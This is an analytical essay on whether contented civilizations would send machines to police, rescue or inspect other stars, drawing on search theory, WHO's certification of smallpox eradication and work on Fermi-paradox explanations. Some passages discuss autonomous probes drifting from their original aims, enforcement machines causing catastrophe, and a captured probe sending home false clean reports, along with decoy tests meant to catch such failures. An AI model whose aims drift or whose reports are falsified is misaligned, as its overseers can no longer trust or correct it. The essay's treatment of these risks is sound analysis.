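A police probe 50,000 light-years away that asked Earth for instructions would wait 100,000 years for an answer. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* describes these distances as somewhat reassuring because they would make a unified tyranny difficult to maintain, but they wouldn't prevent a local one. The police would have to decide for themselves when to act, and nobody they treated unfairly could appeal to a higher authority in time.

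Police who make their own decisions may also change their aims. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a species spreading from star to star in many short hops would tend to evolve towards rapid expansion, because the colonies that cared most about expanding would found the most new ones. Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan largely avoids this, because probes launched directly from home to every galaxy need at most about two further rounds of settlement, which leaves little opportunity for selection. However, the machines would still have to keep their original aims for billions of years after they arrived, while repairing and replacing themselves, and limiting the rounds of settlement does not help prevent faults from developing within a colony.

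The police would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose each of 100 billion systems has a one-in-a-million chance of committing a galaxy-ending act if nobody intervenes. To keep the total risk to 1%, the police could miss no more than one attempt in ten million. They would also have to be just as unlikely to cause a disaster themselves. If police machines powerful enough to stop such an act could also commit one, and each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, disaster would be practically certain even if every settler behaved perfectly.

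Identical machines could be safer. If they all run the same program and fail only when it contains a fatal flaw, a 0.1% chance of that flaw makes the total risk 0.1%, whereas 100 billion separate chances of failure would add up. But if the flaw existed, the machines meant to police the rule would fail too, leaving none to stop the rest.

A fixed program also can't respond to dangers its designers never thought of. Stone suggests sending updates from a central location as people learn more, but notes that the centre would be a single point of failure. Anyone who captured it could send new orders to the whole force. Updates would also take tens of thousands of years to cross the Galaxy, and a dangerous discovery might travel just as fast. It seems impossible for the police to be safe from tampering and also learn everything they need to know.

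### Whether anyone should police the universe

Even a perfectly reliable force might be morally wrong. Stone worries that an enforcer able to monitor communications, draw borders and eliminate civilizations that expand too far would be "in deep tension with free will". The people it governed might never have agreed to its rule, and civilizations that evolved after it arrived would have had no chance to agree beforehand.

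How serious this is depends a lot on the rule. A ban on triggering vacuum decay protects the people under it as well as everyone else, and it needn't affect anything else they do. The ban Armstrong and Sandberg's police enforce is much harder to defend. Because another civilization would prefer the stars to stay empty, it confines people who may only want to live somewhere else. A zoo keeps its inhabitants ignorant of facts they would very much like to know.

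The goal of having no breaches also gives no reason to leave anyone alive. No one can break the rule on a planet without people, and destroying a civilization before it learns to build large accelerators might be easier than watching it forever. Negative utilitarianism has the same problem.

A civilization can avoid this by accepting constraints on how it pursues the goal. Its police might be allowed to disable a machine but not to kill people on suspicion that they will build one. Some attempts that harsher police would have prevented will then succeed. If the constraints raised the share of attempts that police miss from one in ten million to one in 100,000, the risk across those 100 billion systems would rise from 1% to 63%. A civilization that refused to kill on suspicion would have to accept that risk or find a better way to detect real attempts.

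## Verifying that no threat exists anywhere

Police can respond only to breaches they notice, and a civilization that has never seen a hostile probe may still want to know that there are none. No single observation can establish this, because there could be a probe at another star, although one confirmed sighting would disprove it. A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a threat if there was one.

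To confirm that no threat exists, a civilization must be correct as well as confident. If it only wanted to feel confident, it could edit away its doubts without examining any stars. It also needs a threshold for when to stop checking, such as a 99% probability that no threat exists. Otherwise it might keep checking forever, like the machine that keeps recounting its paperclips.

### One hidden threat

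Suppose a civilization thinks there is a 50% chance that a single threat is hidden at one of many equally likely sites, and a 50% chance that there is no threat at all. It inspects 90% of the sites perfectly and finds nothing. If there is a threat, it had a 10% chance of escaping this search. If there isn't, the search was certain to find nothing. The probability of a threat is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 0.09.$$

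More generally, let $p$ be the probability of a threat before the search, $c$ the share of sites inspected, and $d$ the chance that an inspection detects the threat if it is there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{p\,(1-cd)}{1-p\,cd}.$$

| Sites inspected | Chance of detecting the threat at its site | Probability of a threat after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 9% |
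| 99% | 100% | 1% |
| 100% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 16% |

Only the product $cd$ matters, so visiting every site with instruments that miss a tenth of threats is no better than skipping a tenth of the sites and searching the rest with perfect instruments. To get the probability down to 1%, the civilization has to visit nearly every site and detect nearly every threat at the sites it visits.

The starting probability also matters. A civilization that was 99% sure a threat existed should still put the chance at about 50% after perfectly inspecting 99% of the sites and finding nothing. A civilization that started at 1% should put it at about 0.01%.

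Bernard Koopman and other scientists developed search theory to help the US Navy hunt submarines during the Second World War. For a target that stays still, the basic rule is to look next wherever a unit of effort adds most to the chance of finding it. If inspections detect 90% of threats, a second look at a site adds only a tenth as much as the first. So if every look takes the same effort, the civilization should inspect every site once before inspecting any twice. But travelling between stars takes far more effort than inspecting them, so a probe that has already arrived should look again if doing so takes less than a tenth of the effort of visiting a new star.

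If one look detects a threat 90% of the time, two looks that fail independently will detect it 99% of the time. But if a probe's instruments can't detect a machine buried a kilometre underground, the probe will miss it no matter how many times it looks.

### From rare to absent

Astronomers already have to work out what they could conclude from finding nothing. *What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) considers a survey of planets that looks for a feature, such as signs of life, and never finds it. Astronomers would need about 40 perfect observations to be 99.9% confident that fewer than 20% of such planets have the feature, and about 80 to be equally confident that fewer than 10% do.

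NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory might examine 25 planets. According to *Habitable Worlds Observatory Living Worlds Working Group* (2026), if it found no signs of life on any of them, astronomers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of similar planets nearby have observable life. (The simplest calculation gives about 93%, since $0.9^{25}$ is about 0.07.)

These results help estimate how common life is, but they are far from showing that there is none. Finding nothing at a million stars would show, with 99.9% confidence, that fewer than about seven stars in a million have a threat. In a galaxy of 250 billion stars, up to 1.7 million could still have one.

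A partial search is much better at ruling out a large number of threats than at ruling out just one. If there were 100 threats at random sites, a perfect inspection of 10% of the sites would have a 99.997% chance of finding at least one. A threat that has copied itself widely should therefore be fairly easy to find.

Looking at more places can't always make up for unreliable observations. Angerhausen and colleagues show that if half of the planets in a survey don't belong there, astronomers can compensate by observing twice as many. But if 5% of the negative results are missed positives, the estimated share of planets with the feature they are looking for can't fall below 5%, however many planets they observe. This is a pessimistic model of mistakes, because it assumes that there are positives to miss. If there is only one hidden threat, inspectors can miss it at only one site, and independent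 repeat inspections make missing it less likely.

Researchers looking for life usually worry more about false positives than false negatives. *Life on the Edge* (2025) sets false negatives aside and concentrates on false positives, since even a fairly specific sign of life will turn up by accident if astronomers check enough planets. That makes sense for someone who might announce a discovery. A civilization looking for threats would prefer false alarms to misses, but it would need to investigate each alarm, and one false alarm per million stars would mean 250,000 in the Galaxy.

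### How WHO established that smallpox was gone

Smallpox is the only infectious disease that the World Health Organization (WHO) has declared eradicated, and to do so WHO had to show that it no longer existed anywhere on Earth. The last natural case began in Merca, Somalia, on 26 October 1977, but at the time nobody could know that it was the last. Six months later, WHO's director-general warned in a message to a planning meeting that proving the disease's absence was likely to be "no less difficult than containing outbreaks". The message is quoted in *The Completion of Global Certification*, a chapter of WHO's history of the eradication campaign.

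The campaign's staff in Somalia, about 1,600 people, kept searching for two more years. They carried out nine country-wide searches and investigated about 31,000 cases of fever with rash, none of which was smallpox. If each search had only a 70% chance of finding a surviving outbreak, and the searches failed independently, the chance of all nine missing it would be about one in 50,000. The real chance was probably higher, since nomads missed by one search might well be missed by the next.

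War made the Ogaden desert in neighbouring Ethiopia harder to search. Gunmen kidnapped one of the programme's helicopter pilots, guerrillas kidnapped an epidemiologist, and the Somali army's invasion in July 1977 forced all the WHO staff to leave. WHO then arranged for local workers, many of whom had belonged to the Ethiopian programme, to search the area from the Somali side.

WHO required at least two years without a case before certifying a country free of smallpox. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the history, calls the period arbitrary, but there was evidence that it was long enough. Health workers in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria had discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, well short of two years. WHO took special measures in 79 countries and accepted signed declarations from the others. In May 1980, the World Health Assembly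 declared smallpox eradicated.

A box in the same chapter has the heading "The Absence of Evidence is not Evidence of Absence". That is a good warning about places where nobody is looking. In 1971, neither WHO nor the Indian government knew of serious smallpox outbreaks in a refugee camp in West Bengal until an American epidemiologist noticed cases in television news film of the camp. But the heading is too strong for Somalia in 1979, where the absence of cases after nine searches was very good evidence that the disease was gone.

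The searches could succeed because smallpox was unusually easy to detect. It had no animal host, it didn't lie dormant in people, and infections without symptoms were rare and didn't spread. To survive, the virus had to keep making new people visibly ill. It would run out of people to infect in a small, isolated group, and in a city it would cause too many cases to overlook. Yellow fever, by contrast, had been a target for global eradication since 1915, but the goal became unrealistic in the 1930s, when scientists realized that the virus also lived in animals.

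A probe lying dormant in an asteroid doesn't need new victims to persist, so two years without any sign of it, or even two million, would be weak evidence that it wasn't there.

WHO avoided the equivalent problem with smallpox by defining its goal more narrowly. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* explains that eradication meant nobody was ill with smallpox, and didn't require the virus to be extinct. Some experts had wanted to destroy every stock of the virus, but inspecting every laboratory freezer in the world was impracticable. In 1978, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was working with the virus. WHO treated this like an imported case, so it didn't affect the certification. Defining eradication this way was reasonable, but a civilization worried about dormant threats can't exclude them from its goal.

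### Whether telescopes are enough

If a civilization could inspect other stars from home, it wouldn't have to send anything to them. Ćirković expects advanced civilizations to build "big eyes" and "big ears", and says they can easily get information from everywhere without a widespread physical presence. But the city-states he describes also keep probes out in the Galaxy, so they don't rely on telescopes alone.

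Present telescopes can't settle even far simpler questions, such as whether the planet TRAPPIST-1e has an atmosphere. It is about 40 light-years away and was discovered roughly ten years ago. Crane (2026), in *Atmosfera di casa*, described it as possibly the most promising place to look for life among the thousands of known planets outside the solar system, but astronomers had not yet confirmed that it has an atmosphere. A month later, Rodriguez (2026), in *El James Webb encuentra la primera pista de una atmósfera*, reported that the James Webb Space Telescope had found the first hint of one.

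Astronomers disagree about whether the atmosphere of K2-18b contains dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from living things such as marine algae. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) cites an analysis in which the observations were only 1.3 times as probable with the gas as without it, and other molecules fitted about equally well. Even carbon dioxide has been hard to confirm. *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18 b and Implications for its Formation* (2025) reports that one team confirmed methane but doubted an earlier detection of carbon dioxide, and that new observations then supported that detection. These gases would be spread through a planet's entire atmosphere, whereas a threat could be far smaller.

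Technology is harder to detect when its owners use less of it. Kopparapu and colleagues calculated that a future space telescope with an eight-metre mirror would need several hundred hours to detect solar panels covering 23% of the land on an Earth-like planet 33 light-years away, seen from the best angle. They estimated that 30 billion people could live comfortably on the power from less than half that area.

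Telescopes will improve, but physics sets some of their limits. To make out a one-metre machine 10 light-years away in visible light, a telescope or array of telescopes would have to be about 58 million kilometres wide, roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun. It still couldn't show anything buried, and a dormant machine inside an asteroid would give off no extra heat because it would be the same temperature as the rock around it.

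Ćirković's own argument about efficiency also counts against relying on telescopes. He points out that light escaping from a city at night is wasted energy, so a wasteful civilization is easier to detect than an efficient one, and a perfectly efficient one would be almost invisible. If he is right, telescopes are most likely to miss the civilizations that waste the least, and one hiding on purpose would presumably be even harder to find.

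Suppose telescopes can detect half of all possible threats, those that give off a lot of light or heat, but can never detect the other half. If the civilization starts with a 50% chance that there is one threat, finding nothing at any star reduces that probability to 33%. Scanning the stars another thousand times leaves it at 33%, because the telescopes miss the same kinds of threat every time. To reduce it further, the civilization needs a different kind of instrument, and for small, dormant or buried threats that probably means one that travels to each star.

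Telescopes would still be useful for deciding where to send probes first. They could also rule out the most conspicuous threats, such as a civilization that had surrounded most of the stars in its galaxy with solar collectors. That might be enough for a civilization that thought small threats were very unlikely or not very dangerous, but a replicating probe is dangerous despite its small size.

### A clean result goes out of date

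Light from K2-18b that reached Earth in 2026 left in 1902. A radio message sent back that year would arrive in 2150, and a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive in about 3266. News from a system $D$ light-years away is $D$ years old, and any response takes at least another $D$ years to arrive.

This is less of a problem for a civilization that only wants to protect its home, because the threat also has to travel. If something hostile leaves a star $D$ light-years away at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, and an observer there reports the launch at once, home gets a warning of

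$$\frac{D}{v} - D$$

years. For a star 1,000 light-years away, that is 250 years if the threat travels at 80% of the speed of light, but only about 10 years at 99%. A civilization that wants nobody anywhere to be in danger gets no such comfort. By the time it hears of the threat, anyone living near that star may have been dead for 1,000 years.

Clean results also expire. Suppose a new threat appears somewhere in the Galaxy once every million years on average, and that every report reaching home is 50,000 years old. Even if all the reports are perfect and none mentions a threat, the chance that no new one has appeared since is

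$$e^{-0.05} \approx 95\%.$$

Better instruments can't raise this figure. Enforcing a rule against new threats could raise it, but only if police stayed in each system.

Threats can also move. WHO grouped Ethiopia, Somalia, Kenya and Djibouti for certification because nomads and refugees constantly crossed their borders, and it had all four inspected in the same month. Inspectors spreading out from one star can't search the whole Galaxy in a month. A hostile probe could slip past them into a system they have already cleared, unless they leave monitors there for as long as the guarantee is meant to last.

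Smallpox also required monitoring after it was declared eradicated in 1980. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) lists the precautions taken, which included an international register of rumours, a reserve of vaccine and supervision of the remaining laboratory stocks. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, WHO recorded 131 rumours of smallpox from 1980 to 1986, all of them false alarms. Many were cases of chickenpox or measles, and 42 were mistakes by news media. The number of laboratories holding the virus fell from 75 in 1975 to two by the start of 1984.

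WHO could soon relax some of these precautions. By 1986, its advisory committee thought the vaccine reserve, enough for about 300 million people, was no longer necessary. Any surviving chain of infection would have become obvious by then. A civilization watching for threats in space couldn't relax in the same way, because a dormant machine might wait much longer and new civilizations might build new machines. It would have as much reason to keep watching after a billion years as on the first day, unless it had learned that new threats were less likely than it had feared.

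### The farthest colony that can report home

Within the Galaxy, reports are slow but they do arrive, whereas colonies beyond a certain distance can never signal home. Olson derives that distance by treating the radius of the reachable universe, $R_{\max}$, as a budget. He puts it at 16.6 billion light-years, and everything that happens after launch has to fit into it:

1. A probe travels a distance $R$ at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light. In the same time light could have gone $R/v$, so the journey uses $R/v$ of the budget.
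2. The probe sends a report home at the speed of light, which uses another $R$.
3. The report can arrive only if $R/v + R$ is no more than $R_{\max}$.

The farthest colony that can report home is therefore at a distance of

$$R_1 = \frac{v\,R_{\max}}{1+v}.$$

A probe that doesn't have to report can get as far as $vR_{\max}$. Dividing the first distance by the second gives $1/(1+v)$. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the final volume that can report is

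$$\frac{1}{(1+v)^3}.$$

By the same method, colonies in $1/(1+2v)^3$ of the volume can send a report home and receive an answer, because the answer adds a third journey between home and the colony.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Farthest colony (billion light-years) | Farthest that can report (billion light-years) | Volume that can report | Volume that can report and get an answer |
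|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 75% | 58% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 5.5 | 30% | 13% |
| 80% | 13.3 | 7.4 | 17% | 6% |
| Almost 100% | 16.6 | 8.3 | 13% | 4% |

A slower civilization can hear from a larger share of its colonies, but only because it has fewer distant ones. The volume of space from which it can receive reports still grows with its speed.

Nobody at home can ever confirm that the whole job is finished. No report will ever arrive from beyond the limit, and reports from just inside it take so long that some will always be outstanding. Each report also describes only what a colony found on arrival. Keeping a guarantee up to date requires continuing reports, but home can exchange only a finite number with any galaxy outside the Local Group. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light-years away, can exchange only about 2,770 messages before the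 end of time if each side waits for the other's reply. For the Perseus-Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the number is about 70. There is no such limit within the Local Group, because gravity holds it together.

Home could receive more than 70 reports from Perseus-Pisces if the observers there sent them without waiting for answers. But eventually even those reports would stop arriving, and after that no one at home could tell whether the observers were doing their job.

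### Trusting the inspectors

WHO's commissions had a similar problem on a smaller scale. They could examine only a tiny share of a country's population in a few weeks, so they mostly checked the searchers' work. Follow-up staff revisited villages and houses at random, covering up to 10% of the places searched each month. They also asked people whether they had heard of the reward for reporting smallpox, because if hardly anyone had, the searchers probably hadn't done their job. In 1978, WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case anywhere in the world, and nobody collected it.

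The surveys in western Africa included a check on the teams' work. The more severe kind of smallpox often left permanent scars on the face, so teams examined children up to the age of 15, some of whom were old enough to have caught the disease before it disappeared. A thorough team should therefore find some scarred children. If it found none, its failure to find recent cases was very weak evidence that the disease was gone.

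A civilization could test its probes by planting harmless decoys at some of the stars without giving the probes the decoys' locations. If the probes found 990 of 1,000 decoys, their detection rate would be about 99%, at least for threats that resembled the decoys. This would be good evidence of how often the probes miss things by mistake, but weaker evidence that they would detect an unfamiliar threat. It would be weaker still for an intelligent enemy, which might take control of a probe and send home a false report that it had found nothing.

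Motives can also distort reports. Local officials in Indonesia concealed smallpox cases because they feared punishment for failing to control the disease. In the Ogaden, searchers probably exaggerated the number of suspected cases because reporting them kept them in work. WHO thought its own staff might be biased too, since they had an interest in success, so it asked outside experts to make the final judgement. A senior Brazilian health official chaired the first commission, for South America, which examined the records rather superficially. Its conclusion turned out to be correct, but a careful inspection would have given other countries more reason to believe it.

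Probes of the same design can share a fault. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a flaw that makes every probe unable to detect the threat. If the probes otherwise work perfectly and find nothing at any star, a civilization that initially put the chance of one threat at 50% should still put it at about 2%. Adding probes of a second design, built by people who hadn't seen the first, might reduce that remaining chance.

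Beyond Olson's limit, the home civilization can't check any of this after the probes arrive. It could send a second set of probes to test the first, but then it would have to trust the second set. If it expands at nearly the speed of light, its confidence about seven-eighths of the final volume has to come from tests before launch and from how similar probes behave closer to home. The distant probes may also have copied and repaired themselves many more times than the ones it can check.

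## Whether satisfied civilizations would hold such goals

Rescue missions, police and inspectors all require a civilization that already has a goal of universal scope. If contented civilizations never have such goals, they may stay at home after all. With every step included, the argument for expansion is:

1. Some civilizations have satiable values.
2. Some of these also hold a goal of universal scope, which conditions at distant stars could leave unmet.
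3. They can't meet that goal from home.
4. Sending machines to other stars would take only a small share of their resources.
5. Nothing else they value outweighs the goal.
6. So some civilizations with satiable values expand.

Expanding here means sending machines rather than settlers. The first premise comes from the stay-at-home argument. The third holds for all three main examples, since telescopes can't relieve suffering, stop a breach or find a dormant machine inside an asteroid. The fourth is fairly likely to hold for a civilization that launches a few replicating probes and leaves the rest of the work to the copies they make. The second and fifth premises are about motives, and humanity is the only technological civilization whose motives anyone has been able to study.

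### Concern that weakens with distance

People tend to care most about those near them, and a civilization might do the same. With an additive goal, it could give the suffering at each star a weight that falls with distance. How much distant stars matter in total then depends on how fast the weight falls. If stars are equally dense everywhere, the number at a given distance grows with the square of that distance. A weight that falls with the square of the distance cancels this growth. The stars between 1,000 and 1,100 light-years away then matter as much in total as those within the first 100, so the civilization always has a reason to go farther.

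If the weight instead halves every 100 light-years, about 97% of the civilization's concern lies within 1,000 light-years. The goal still has universal scope by definition, because every star has some weight, but in practice it is nearly local. The civilization would still expand to other systems, since Ivliev counts roughly 10,000 targets within 100 light-years, which implies about ten million within 1,000.

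A civilization might also approve of a universal goal without acting on it. In *A convergence of moral motivations*, Vinding warns that people who endorse impartiality intellectually shouldn't assume that all their thinking is impartial.

Concern that covers only one's own kind is a more serious limit. Suppose a civilization wants no member of its own species to suffer anywhere. This goal applies everywhere, but if nobody has ever left, the civilization can meet it at home. It would have a reason to travel only if some of its people escaped, or if aliens were making copies of them.

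### Leaving others alone

A civilization may think that other worlds are none of its business. If it treats this as a constraint on its own actions, it can still hold a universal goal, and the constraint only limits how it pursues that goal. For example, it might refuse to redesign an alien biosphere but be willing to disable a runaway probe in an empty system.

How much the constraint should limit depends on the reason for it. One possible reason is that failing to help seems less bad than causing harm. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, considers this a bias, because the suffering is just as bad for the victim either way. He asks how we can defend keeping a hundred dollars that would reduce extreme suffering if we can't defend accepting a hundred dollars to cause it.

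This is a good reply to a civilization that stays at home because distant suffering isn't its fault, but not to one that stays because it respects aliens who can make their own decisions or fears making things worse.

### Stopping at good enough

A civilization might be content to remove most of the suffering within reach. Suppose the 1,000 stars again hold ten units of expected suffering, and the civilization will be satisfied when only one unit is left. If every star has the same 1% chance of suffering, it has to visit 900 of them. But if telescopes show that 100 stars have a 9% chance each and the other 900 about 0.1% each, visiting those 100 is enough.

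So a threshold and good telescopes together could spare a civilization most of the journeys. It would still have many to make, since a tenth of the Galaxy's stars is 25 billion. The threshold is a stronger objection to the claim that a contented civilization would send machines to every star than to the claim that it would send any.

### A small wish and a large risk

Having modest wants doesn't prevent a civilization from caring about distant places, but it does make the civilization more cautious. Suppose its comfortable life at home supplies 99.9% of everything it values, and fulfilling a universal goal would supply the other 0.1%. If it stays at home, it keeps 0.999. If it sends probes, it gets 1 when they work and 0 when they malfunction so badly that they destroy everything, including home. With a probability $q$ of that disaster, the civilization should go only if

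$$1 - q > 0.999,$$

so $q$ has to be below 0.1%. A civilization that was miserable at home would have less to lose.

Ivliev makes the choice look easier than this. He argues that sending out backups is rational whenever

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, $V$ is the value it puts on its survival and heritage, and $c$ is the share of its energy that the backups take. Since $c$ is tiny, almost any risk at home seems to justify them. But the formula leaves out the share of the risk that backups would remove, $r$, and the chance that the probes cause a catastrophe themselves, $q$. With those included, and $c$ measured in the same units as $V$, the condition becomes

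$$(pr - q)V > c.$$

If $q$ is larger than $pr$, the civilization should stay at home even if the probes use no energy. The fourth premise therefore supports the fifth less than it seems to.

A civilization that wants to end suffering might stay at home for that very reason if it agreed with Tomasik, who expects colonization to increase total suffering. The fifth premise is more plausible when the goal matters a great deal to the civilization and machines can pursue it with little risk, such as checking nearby systems with probes that can't copy themselves.

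### Whether everyone has to agree

Explaining the Fermi paradox by saying that all advanced aliens stay at home assumes what Armstrong and Sandberg call a "uniformity of motive". Every group able to expand, or at least every such group that can also stop the others, must prefer not to. They point out that evolution wouldn't have selected for such agreement. The agreement would also have to hold across civilizations that had never been in contact, and for whatever values their members later developed, which Armstrong and Sandberg think may stretch credulity.

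If each of 300 independent groups has only a 1% chance of holding a universal goal and acting on it, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. The second premise requires only that some contented civilizations hold such a goal, so variety makes it easier to believe, despite Ćirković's argument that the old motives for expansion will disappear.

But there may be far fewer than 300 independent groups. Advanced civilizations may be extremely rare, and a government that controls every launcher turns billions of people into one group. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, writes about civilizations that have already filled their own galaxy. Once self-replicating spacecraft are cheap, he writes, "even the mildest preference for expansion" in any one of the galaxy's hundred billion systems is enough to start a journey to other galaxies. If each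 system had a one-in-a-billion chance of wanting to go on, about a hundred systems would. A contented civilization with only one system would have a one-in-a-billion chance, so it may stay home fairly easily.

The point about motives also applies to expansion for any reason, and a greedy faction would break the uniformity just as a compassionate one would. It therefore gives little evidence about whether humanity's descendants, for example, will hold a universal goal.

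### Which values end up in space

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) argues that we should expect the most powerful civilizations to have values that favour expansion, because civilizations with such values will take more territory, and within each civilization the groups keenest to expand will end up with the most resources. Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is.

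A goal that is rare among contented civilizations could still account for most of the machines in space. Suppose the Galaxy has 1,000 contented civilizations and only one has a universal goal. If that one puts a machine at each of 250 billion stars, a traveller who picks a star at random will almost certainly find its machine there, even though the other 999 civilizations never left home.

The strength of the selection depends partly on when a civilization settles its values. If it fixes them early, competition within it stops mattering, leaving only competition with other civilizations, which Buhler expects to be much weaker. One commenter on the essay thought both effects were fairly weak, because selection needs many different agents competing for a long time. Another pointed out that if even mildly expansionist civilizations can travel at nearly the speed of light, the most expansionist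 ones can't go much faster.

Agents could also expand first and pursue their real aims later. Buhler cites Carl Shulman's argument that a civilization wanting to fill space with rich, happy lives would spread almost as well as one that wanted only to spread. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* discusses the general form of this idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever ruthless agents do to gain power and then use the power differently. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. He imagines "locusts", which value nothing but growth and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Agents who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would be reluctant to burn it.

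A civilization that only wants suffering to end has an unexpected advantage over most of the locusts' rivals. It has no use for a lifeless galaxy, so burning one for extra speed wouldn't set back its goal. But it can't postpone all of its aims. A civilization that wants happy cities can build them once the stars are secure, while one that wants to end suffering has to avoid causing it as it expands. The computers that run its probes might suffer, or it might start a war. Carlsmith similarly worries that the most competitive strategies may involve suffering or tyranny, which some agents would accept and others wouldn't. Buhler thinks selection is a reason to expect that the most powerful civilizations won't care much about suffering.

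How much a group loses by taking extra care depends on where its rivals are. Suppose a careful group spends 1,000 years testing its probes while a rival launches at once, and both travel at a tenth of the speed of light. If the rival is another civilization 10,000 light-years away, the two waves of probes meet only 50 light-years nearer to the careful group's home than they otherwise would. If the rival is a faction on the same planet, it can reach every star 1,000 years before the careful group does. Caution is therefore a small handicap against distant aliens but a very large one against neighbours, which supports Buhler's view that selection within a civilization would be stronger. A contented civilization that controls its own launches would avoid most of that selection.

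Competition disadvantages some harm-reducing goals more than others. A civilization that wants to stop others from launching replicating probes has a strong reason to set out early, while one that wants to rescue alien animals has good reasons to study the problem first. One that minds causing suffering far more than allowing it may never set out. So if competition is intense, we should expect more civilizations trying to stop probes than trying to rescue animals.

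Carlsmith's remedy is to limit the competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locusts. Bargaining with locusts wouldn't work, because they don't mind the waste that everybody else wants to avoid. He also fears this remedy, because the control it requires could lead to tyranny or stagnation. A contented civilization that wanted to enforce such limits everywhere would have a reason to expand.

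Competition might also make values less varied. Riché's *The Convergent Path to the Stars* reviews a series of races, most of them nearly winner-takes-all, along with filters that should narrow the range of values among those who shape space-faring civilizations. If he is right, the agreement that Armstrong and Sandberg doubt becomes more likely. But these civilizations would presumably agree on values that help win races, and a preference for staying at home isn't obviously one of them.

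### What a thin presence would look like

Contented civilizations may expand even though we haven't seen any do so. The largest searches have looked for civilizations that use so much starlight that their waste heat would be visible from other galaxies. Olson reports that the largest search could have detected such heat from about 100,000 nearby galaxies and found none. This isn't very surprising, even for civilizations this conspicuous, because in nearly all of the 81 scenarios he models, the nearest visible one would be at least 250 million light-years away.

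The searches provide almost no evidence about whether there are machines that only watch or occasionally intervene. If every star in the Galaxy had a machine that used a kilowatt, about as much as a small heater, the machines together would use less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. A probe's rocket might be visible while the probe braked, but Armstrong and Sandberg think we would be lucky to notice something so brief. They conclude that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

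Ivliev's paper of June 2026 builds an explanation of the Fermi paradox on this kind of expansion, which he calls the quiet expansion filter. It concerns civilizations with AI-run industry that can maintain and extend itself away from the home planet. He estimates, very roughly, that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having this. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. Once a civilization has such industry, probes become cheap and useful. They can preserve its knowledge and its biology, observe other worlds, and keep it from depending on a single star.
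2. Civilizations have different values, so it is unlikely that all of them would refuse.
3. The expansion would be quiet. Light probes would hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and limit their own copying.
4. One such civilization could spread across the Galaxy in around ten million years, yet nobody has found a trace of one here.
5. So old, stable civilizations with this kind of industry probably never arose anywhere that could have reached us.

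Ivliev's argument requires at least some civilizations to keep going until they reach the Solar System, but a civilization that only wants backups or archives can stop after a few nearby stars. A goal of universal scope would give civilizations a reason to continue, so his argument would be stronger if it used one of the three main examples instead of backups.

The fourth step also fits badly with the third. Ivliev says that the absence of artifacts is informative whether expansion is loud or quiet, but also that searches for artifacts remain underdeveloped. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a small machine is somewhere in the Solar System, and existing searches had a 1% chance of finding it if it was there. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to 49.7%. Ivliev may be right that nobody came, but so far the main evidence is that we haven't seen anything large.

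### Whether anyone could test it

A hypothesis is hard to test if we would expect an empty sky whether or not it were true. In *Hidden universal expansion*, Armstrong suggested that an expanding civilization might conceal itself until it had surrounded its neighbours, so that they couldn't flee. One commenter said that such speculation was about as reasonable as asking why angels and demons conceal themselves, but had no objection to theories in which aliens go unnoticed without trying to hide.

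That distinction helps the case for a thin presence. Armstrong thinks it is hard to explain why a civilization would hide permanently, since even a sleeping one should be gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of its galaxies. A civilization that doesn't want the gas or the stars would leave them alone whether or not it was trying to hide. Its machines would be hard to find because they are small, and another commenter noted that a few thousand tons of equipment in each system would be compatible with the silence.

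Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, relies on deliberate hiding. He argues that any advanced civilization, whatever its ultimate goals, has reason to gather information and remove threats to its existence, so it might watch inhabited planets secretly and end potential rivals before they become dangerous. He therefore argues for taking seriously the idea that aliens are active on Earth now. This is a plausible motive for hiding here, but it isn't evidence that aliens have come. The motive also doesn't depend on a universal goal, since a civilization that cared only about its own safety would share it.

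Ivliev accepts that quiet expansion is hard to distinguish from no expansion, and proposes looking for artifacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. If sensitive searches keep finding nothing, he thinks that would strengthen the case that civilizations rarely reach the necessary stage. This makes his hypothesis partly testable, but there are many asteroids to search, and a small discovery would fit his account of quiet expansion while refuting his claim that nobody reached us.

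The three main examples also lead to different predictions about the Solar System. Rescuers who had arrived and decided to act would presumably have changed Earth by now, but animals still suffer here. Inspectors looking for threats might have left just a small observer, which only a thorough search would find. Police enforcing a ban would have had no reason to act yet, because nobody on Earth has broken it. If the ban is on replicating probes, the best test would be to launch one, although a civilization that suspected police were present might prefer to search the asteroids first.
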